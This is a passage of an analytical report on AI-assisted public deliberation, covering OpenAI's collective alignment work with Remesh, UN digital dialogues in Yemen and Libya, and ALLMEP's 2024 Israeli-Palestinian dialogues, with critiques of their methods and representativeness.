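The final vote is the best answer to worries about the facilitators, because 1,000 new people judged every clause and could have rejected any of them. But they voted on only one text, so their support shows that they found the guidelines acceptable, not that they would have preferred them to, say, a set written by OpenAI's own staff. Without a second text, it's hard to know how much of the 75 to 81% support came from the democratic process and how much any sensible, cautious set of rules would have received.

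Irwin said on Sanity Check that the team spent 10 to 15 minutes explaining to participants what AI is and how it can go wrong before asking for their opinions. He had rarely needed to do this in peace polls, because people in a war zone understand the war. The team also asked participants how much they knew about AI and how often they used it, so that it could compare their answers by familiarity, but the published table of support by group omits this comparison. Everyone got the same material, whatever they already knew. Konya and colleagues say the process only works for issues that the public can learn about quickly, and they suggest longer sessions with experts, or chatbots that tailor the explanation to each person. Citizens' assemblies give their members much more time, but they can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

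### Opinion change and trust

The team took changes of opinion as evidence of real deliberation. Before and after the first two dialogues in each run, it asked participants whether the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. Each time, more people said yes afterwards. The team also pointed to the rise in support for the guidelines during the final dialogues.

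Neither result is strong evidence of deliberation. The paper reports no control group of people who answered the same questions twice without the dialogue in between. Some participants may have changed their answers because they sensed what the organizers hoped to hear, or because the guidelines had become familiar. The question about public insight also measures confidence in this kind of exercise, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about how an AI should discuss vaccines, which is the kind of change deliberation is supposed to produce. In the team's outline for the final dialogue, the question about overall support comes after the clauses, so the headline figures are probably the second, higher measurements.

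A vote taken in the fall of 2023 is also a weak guide to what people want now. According to OpenAI, many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. This supports the clause on regular updates that opens each set of guidelines.

Across all the dialogues, 87% of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 75% tended to trust the process and 79% believed that the team would use their contributions appropriately. Trust was 69% in the first dialogues, 76% in the second and 82% in the last, though the participants and tasks were different each time.

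The wording limits what these ratings can show. Participants first read a short, favorable description of the process, which said its purpose was to reflect the informed consensus of the public. They then said whether they would trust it to produce a policy that reflected that consensus. The question about their contributions referred to the policy document, so the 79% weren't predicting that OpenAI would change ChatGPT. The participants were also paid volunteers who had stayed to the end, from a pool that was unusually positive about AI. A policy's legitimacy also depends on people who took no part, and the team didn't ask any of them.

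OpenAI drew the stronger conclusion that the team's mix of AI tools and human steps, such as expert editing and a final vote, had kept the public's trust in the process. The ratings are consistent with this, but they can't show that the human steps made the difference, because the team never tried a version without them.

### What OpenAI did with public input

In Northern Ireland, the people who agreed on the questions would also sign or reject the settlement. The Remesh team had no equivalent group. OpenAI paid for the work and heard the results, but it had said from the start that the results wouldn't be binding.

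In January 2024, OpenAI announced a new "Collective Alignment" team, which would build a system for collecting public input on how its models behave and run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes. The natural place for such input was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, first released in 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

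OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gives a much fuller account of a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time and differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these differences to draft changes to the Spec.

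The 80% figure is less reassuring than it seems because some of the agreement may reflect the ranking model's training rather than the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, put off others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". According to LLMBase, a site that summarizes AI news, the company clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, refused to allow tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. There may be good reasons for such refusals. OpenAI points out that participants judged single conversations and had no reason to think about risks like mass political manipulation. It also lists "legitimacy concerns" among the study's limitations, because people may find a largely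 automated process hard to follow, and says it never checked its final proposals with the participants.

The Remesh team put a finished text to a public vote, but no company had to use it. OpenAI's project changed the rules for real products without a public vote on the changes. Its participants also didn't talk to one another, so the project kept little of the collective dialogue. Neither the August 2025 account nor the company's 2026 account of how it writes the Spec mentions the guidelines on medical advice, wars or vaccines. The grant program seems to have influenced OpenAI, since it led to a team and a line of research, but there is no sign that the company adopted the rules the public had approved.

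In 2026 OpenAI invites public comment on its Model Spec but still makes the final decisions. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, continued the research with a method for finding the values behind people's preferences, and released the data for others to use. In March, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that collective alignment is one of the ways it gathers public feedback, and that many changes had come from such feedback. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. On October 29 the company reorganized the whole Model Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance.

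Other projects have taken public input further in some ways. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected principles from the public on Polis, another online deliberation platform, and trained a language model to follow them. This shows that a developer can build public input into a model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has used Remesh for its Global Dialogues, a series of discussions about AI that began in 2024 and draws people from dozens of countries. The series comes closer to the global sample that Konya and colleagues said they wanted, but it doesn't oblige any AI company to act on the results.

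### Criticism from outside

The journalist Perrigo, in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, asks what will happen when the public's wishes conflict with the incentives of capital. The 2023 project doesn't show this, because its guidelines, such as advising users to see a doctor and linking to sources, required little sacrifice from OpenAI. A popular rule that reduced the company's revenue or delayed a product would be a better test.

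Perrigo also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of direct democracy on a mass scale: "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences." Revel and Pénigaud dispute the assumption behind this, arguing that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they are asked and that surveys seldom capture them objectively. They think these tools can help explore opinion and find possible agreements, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions that politicians have already made.

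If Revel and Pénigaud are right, making the guidelines binding on OpenAI would have had drawbacks. A sample skewed too far in favor of AI, working from a draft that three people had selected, is a poor basis for binding rules. It would be more reasonable to ask a company to respond publicly to each recommendation and explain any refusal. OpenAI did some of this in 2025 when it explained why it had not adopted certain changes.

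### Irwin's own view of AI

Irwin has reservations about online methods, despite his part in the project. He told Sanity Check that he had worked with Remesh's tools mostly online, particularly during the pandemic, and had found it "very frustrating". He prefers to sit down with people on each side of a conflict and talk for a couple of hours over coffee, because otherwise they just repeat the party's message. He recalled that Remesh's founders had written that they might not understand the context of a conflict.

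He sees advantages in the technology. He said a dialogue with 1,000 people is like having all of them in one focus group, and since everyone answers anonymously, a few dominant people can't sway the rest. But he objects to using it in place of long conversations, which he thinks should come first. The 2023 process had no obvious place for such conversations. Its experts commented on drafts, but members of the public interacted only through short written answers on a screen.

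These are views about how to find out what people think. Konya has made much broader proposals for using such technology to align AI and powerful institutions with "the will of humanity", which shouldn't be credited to Irwin. A similar phrase appears in their joint 2023 paper. But Irwin is listed in Konya's later paper on the subject only as a participant in the forum behind it, with a statement that taking part does not imply endorsement.

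For peace polling, Irwin advises giving politicians ownership of the research "so they can't walk away from it". He didn't apply this to AI companies in the interview, but it fits them well. A company's decision-makers would need to agree on the questions and the method before anyone votes, and commit to publishing the results even if they are inconvenient.

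## What have AI-assisted dialogues achieved in real conflicts?

In 2008 and 2009, long before OpenAI funded his work, Irwin polled Israelis and Palestinians about a peace settlement. He did not use AI. He told The Conversation that he met political parties on all sides, including Hamas, the Islamist movement that controlled Gaza, and that only Benjamin Netanyahu refused to see him. Netanyahu became Israel's prime minister at the end of March 2009, a few weeks before the results came out.

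The dialogues that the UN and others have since run on Remesh are much quicker than a peace poll, and they have found agreement among people who rarely get to hear one another. There is little evidence so far that they have changed the course of a war.

### A peace poll without peace talks

Irwin's team spent fifteen months on the Israeli and Palestinian poll, according to Browne's *Poll shows public endorsement of two-state solution in Middle East*. The team drew the poll's options from problems and solutions named by politicians and ordinary people in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Respondents chose one of five answers on each issue, such as where new borders should run.

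OneVoice, which campaigns for a Palestinian state alongside Israel, commissioned the poll. Its announcement, PeaceWorks' *OneVoice Poll Reaffirms Popular Mandate for Two State Solution* (2009), called two states the only resolution that the vast majority on both sides could accept. Irwin concluded from public opinion that this settlement should be easier to reach than power sharing had been in Northern Ireland.

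An independent charity had paid for the polls in Northern Ireland, but the sponsor of this poll already had a preferred answer. In *One Voice Manufacturing Consent for Israeli Apartheid*, Abunimah objected that the poll never asked Israelis about a single state in which both peoples would be equal citizens, and that almost every question after the first assumed two states. Abunimah favors a single state, but the complaint also holds by Irwin's own standards, because one of the three rules he published that year was that all the communities answer all the questions.

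Irwin attributes the lack of progress since then to Israel's failure to learn the lessons of the Northern Ireland peace process. A simpler explanation is that, unlike in Belfast, there were no negotiators in a position to use the results. Israeli and Palestinian leaders weren't negotiating in April 2009, because their last talks had broken off when war began in Gaza the previous December.

### The UN's dialogues in Yemen and Libya

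By 2020 the UN had mediators and some kind of peace process in both Yemen and Libya, but no quick way to find out what the public thought. It turned to Irwin for help. Daanish Masood, of the innovation unit in the UN's political and peacebuilding department, was probably the link between Irwin and Remesh. He had worked with Konya on the 2019 test of Remesh's vote predictions. Irwin later wrote two papers with Masood, Konya and Martin Wählisch, also of the UN, about the UN's experience, including one on Libya in 2021.

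Masood led the first dialogue, which the UN envoy's office for Yemen held on June 8 and 9, 2020. More than 500 Yemenis spent three hours online discussing a ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian aid. The office's own account, *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, calls it the first use of the technology in an active UN mediation. Two participants interviewed in it both liked the anonymity. The journalist Ahmed Baider thought it had let people speak freely, but he had to keep refreshing the page because his connection was slow. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid group, left most of the open questions unanswered because the next one kept appearing before she had finished typing.

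Her complaint is serious for a collective dialogue. People who type slowly or have a poor connection can still vote, but only on what faster people wrote. The software can estimate how they would have voted on other answers, but it can't supply ideas that nobody had time to submit.

The Libyan dialogues were larger. Libya had rival governments in the east and west, each with foreign backers, and a civil war that began in 2019 had just wound down. On October 16, 2020, about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 joined a two-hour session run by the UN mission there, UNSMIL. The vast majority agreed that the conflict had no military solution. They blamed foreign intervention above all, backed an international audit of the central bank and wanted elections as soon as possible. Participants most often answered "war" when the moderator asked what would happen if the current efforts failed.

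Stephanie Williams, the acting head of the mission, put questions to another 1,000 participants on January 17, 2021. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% wanted national elections on December 24 of that year and 69% wanted a single interim government until then. Williams promised to use the answers in all the talks the UN was running.

There were five Libyan dialogues in five months. In an interview with Costa (2025), *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, Williams described using the results to answer opponents of elections who claimed that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted them. Mitchell had answered Paisley with a poll in much the same way. But the Libyan parties had no stake in the questions, so they could still dismiss the answers.

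### How much the Libyan dialogues changed

The ceasefire of October 23, 2020, came a week after the first dialogue. Enterprise, summarizing a Washington Post report, made the boldest claim about the dialogue's role, that the responses went to the ceasefire negotiations as the mass opinion of the public. They may well have, and they may have helped, but a week is very little time for a new source of public opinion to change either side's position. The military talks were already in their fourth round, and the heads of the rival authorities had both called for a ceasefire in August.

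The January results also came late. The Libyan delegates to the UN's political talks had agreed the previous November on an election date and on forming an interim government, so the public was endorsing an existing plan. The delegates chose the interim government in February 2021. Three-quarters of the participants had wanted the December elections, but evidence of public support couldn't force Libya's leaders to hold a vote that might remove them, and the elections did not take place.

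It is also unclear how well the participants represented Libyans. Women made up at most 15% of the participants in each of the five dialogues, according to the UN's own submission to an AI research center (IRCAI, *AI for Peacebuilding*, 2021). Suppose 80% of the men and 53% of the women had wanted December elections. A session with 15% women would have shown 76% support, while one with equal numbers of men and women would have shown about 67%. The published summary has no breakdown by sex, so readers can't correct for this. The UN team says it analyzed the answers of women, ethnic minorities and people from the south separately, which at least gave the mediators a chance to notice differences.

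The UN wrote the summaries and had an interest in the results. Zaptia (2021), in *Libyans fear obstructive status quo, want elections, end of transition, support ceasefire*, pointed out that the UN's report of the January session contained no criticism of the UN, although Libyans on social media often criticized it fiercely. People who hated the UN may have stayed away from a UN event, or the mission may have left their comments out. Publishing all the answers, as Irwin's rules for peace polls require, would have shown which it was.

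The harshest criticism comes from Ali Altiok, a doctoral student at the University of Notre Dame who interviewed participants in the Libyan and Yemeni sessions. In *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, preliminary findings presented in April 2023, Altiok argued that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy risks, broke the principle of doing no harm, and reproduced colonial relations between foreign experts and local people. The abstract gives no examples and no number of interviews, so the charges of harm are hard to assess. The point about access has better support, from Luqman and Baider and from the UN's own figures on women.

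Some of the people who ran the UN's program now share part of this concern. In *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, Wählisch and Kufus (2025) warn against using technology for its own sake and recommend combining online sessions with in-person meetings. They say the UN studied who was online in a country before it began any dialogue there. Their main reservation is that peace dialogues are often meant to build trust rather than reach conclusions, and software that summarizes people's answers doesn't help them build trust any faster. Irwin prefers to talk with people at length over coffee for much the same reason.

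Even so, the method spread, and by 2025 the UN had run more than 60 collective dialogues on Remesh, in countries including Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

The best-documented attempt to find agreement between opposing sides during a war took place from April to July 2024, when Remesh worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian civil society groups. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza that followed, even people who had worked for peace for years found it hard to talk to one another.

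The case study is the 2025 paper by Konya and colleagues mentioned earlier. Irwin is not among its seven authors. His only documented role is the "helpful conversations and input" for which the acknowledgements thank him and several others. But the method grew out of the 2023 guidelines project, which he helped design.

The organizers held a separate round for each of three groups before bringing them together. Israeli Jews went first, then Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, then Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom a division into two sides would have overlooked. The first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, so the organizers chose Israeli Jews, who belonged to the more powerful side.

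Each round followed the same sequence:

1. Participants joined a video call and then a live collective dialogue, which stayed open for a few days for people who had missed it.
2. Software picked out the answers with support across the groups compared.
3. GPT-4 listed the separate ideas in those answers, then wrote a clear version of each, keeping the participants' own phrases where it could.
4. Native speakers checked the wording, and a group with members from each side decided whether the statements were fair.
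5. All the participants voted on all the statements, with no estimated votes.

Between rounds, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results and planned the next set of questions. People from both sides also reviewed the questions before participants saw them. This made the process closer to a peace poll than the 2023 project was. But the reviewers were peacebuilders, and no government or armed group had agreed to anything.

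In the separate rounds, participants named their "red lines", meaning acts or statements that would make further dialogue impossible. They listed the lines they wouldn't let the other side cross and the lines they wouldn't cross themselves. Konya and colleagues then paired the top demands of Israeli Jews and of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza with limits that the other group had set for itself:

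| Who objected | What they would not accept | Related limit the other group set itself |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | Harming Israeli citizens, or justifying the October 7 attack | No supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews | Calling for Israel's destruction | No refusing to recognize the Israeli side |
| Palestinians | Calling for forced displacement | No talk of deporting Palestinians |
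| Palestinians | Denying the existence of the other and the rights of Palestinians | No depriving Palestinians of human rights |
| Palestinians | Supporting the war on Gaza and calling the army moral | No harming Palestinian civilians |

The pair on displacement matches closely, but the last pair is a much looser match because many Israelis would say they oppose harming civilians and also support the army. Konya and colleagues call the pairs only "arguably related", but knowing that the other side had set itself any such limits seems to have made people more willing to meet.

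One red line the software found was the Israeli objection to justifying October 7. When the planning group discussed it, some people worried that it would stop Palestinians from talking about why the attack had happened. The group had to work out what the objection covered by talking it through. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant describing its causes. Participants could explain the attack but not justify it, and people used this distinction in later discussions too.

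### What the joint round agreed

About 120 people took part in the joint round, which ran in Hebrew, Arabic and English. It produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Every statement had at least 84% support in each of the three groups, and every demand had at least 90%.

The top demand was "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", with at least 92% in each group. Participants also ranked the demands. A first place earned one point, a second place half a point, a third place a third of a point and so on, and each group counted equally however many members it had. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88 out of a possible 1, while none of the others scored above 0.33. Anyone who didn't put it first gave it half a point at most, so around 76% or more must have ranked it first:

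(0.76 × 1) + (0.24 × ½) = 0.88

The demand combined what each side most urgently wanted, which is how negotiators often build a compromise. It left out how long a ceasefire should last and which prisoners Israel should release in exchange, the questions holding up the real negotiations. ALLMEP put the demands into a joint letter for its lobbying. Israel and Hamas didn't agree on a ceasefire until January 2025, and Konya and colleagues do not claim that the letter contributed.

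Among the messages to the region, at least 96% of each group supported both peoples' right to self-determination. The lowest figure, 84%, was for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. This was also one of the most specific statements, and the participants ranked it second of the five. Konya and colleagues recognize that software used to find agreement tends to favor vague and harmless statements, and they suggest measuring how concrete a statement is as well as how many people support it.

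The 84% minimum applies only to the statements the project chose to publish. ALLMEP says the 2024 dialogues also found points of divergence, but the case study leaves out most of the results and gives no figures for any single group. The organizers feared someone would use such details to stir up further division. This is a good reason for secrecy in wartime, but it means outsiders can't tell how many statements failed, or how badly. With 120 people in three groups, the groups averaged only 40 members.

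Translation was another difficulty. Google Translate put each person's statement into the other two languages during the live session, and no human checked the translations before people voted. The organizers told participants this and asked them to write plainly. They also ran small blind tests in which native speakers compared statements GPT-4 produced from different versions of the prompts. The reviewers in the separate rounds always preferred the version with prompts and examples in their own language. Language models can respond differently in Hebrew and Arabic. For example, Wählisch and Kufus cite an experiment in which an older model, GPT-3.5, gave death tolls for Israeli airstrikes that were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic.

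The participants were anonymous because an honest answer could put someone in danger. The technical team came mostly from the United States and Britain, so the organizers made sure it included both Israelis and Palestinians. The people who ran the process also wrote the account of it. The project shows that the method could work under those conditions, but without a comparison group, it can't show whether a few well-run meetings would have produced the same letter. The clearest gain was speed. Konya and colleagues say that agreeing on the wording of such statements can take months, and GPT-4 cut the drafting to a few hours.

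### From peacebuilders to the public

Everyone in the 2024 dialogues had already chosen to work for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most Israelis or Palestinians thought. It does show that people with strong ties to each side could sign the same text during the war, which many in the field had doubted. Pollsters could also test the wording of that text with other Israelis and Palestinians.

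ALLMEP has since turned the project into a continuing program, described on its page ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*. In June 2025, before international meetings on the two-state solution in Paris and New York, it held a dialogue and a follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders. They discussed what they could do to end the war, what help they needed from abroad and what to tell world leaders. The 2024 figures don't include this new exercise. Around 100 people took part in that year's three separate rounds and around 120 in the joint one. Some probably did both, and the project hasn't published a total.

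The public phase began in February 2025, with online dialogues and polls on shared values, security and Israel's relations with its neighbors. In September, ALLMEP reported on surveys of Israelis, Palestinians and Americans. Support for diplomacy, especially for a regional agreement that included a Palestinian state, was much higher than support for annexation or a long conflict.

A Pew Research Center survey from early 2025 was bleaker, finding that only 21% of Israelis thought Israel and an independent Palestinian state could coexist peacefully. The two findings are compatible, because people can prefer a deal to endless war and still doubt that it would hold. But a politician who opposes a Palestinian state could quote the Pew result as easily as ALLMEP quotes its own. Irwin's scale would help here because it includes a "tolerable" option.

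ALLMEP describes its public samples as representative, and representative samples are hard to get in the Palestinian territories. Konya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no nationally representative online panel existed for the West Bank and Gaza. They proposed holding the dialogue online with a varied group, then taking the final vote by telephone and in person to include people in refugee camps and villages with poor internet access.

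The latest study on ALLMEP's timeline dates from September 2025. The program has brought Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders into the same dialogue, but it has surveyed the two publics separately. ALLMEP still describes a dialogue between ordinary Israelis and Palestinians as an aspiration.
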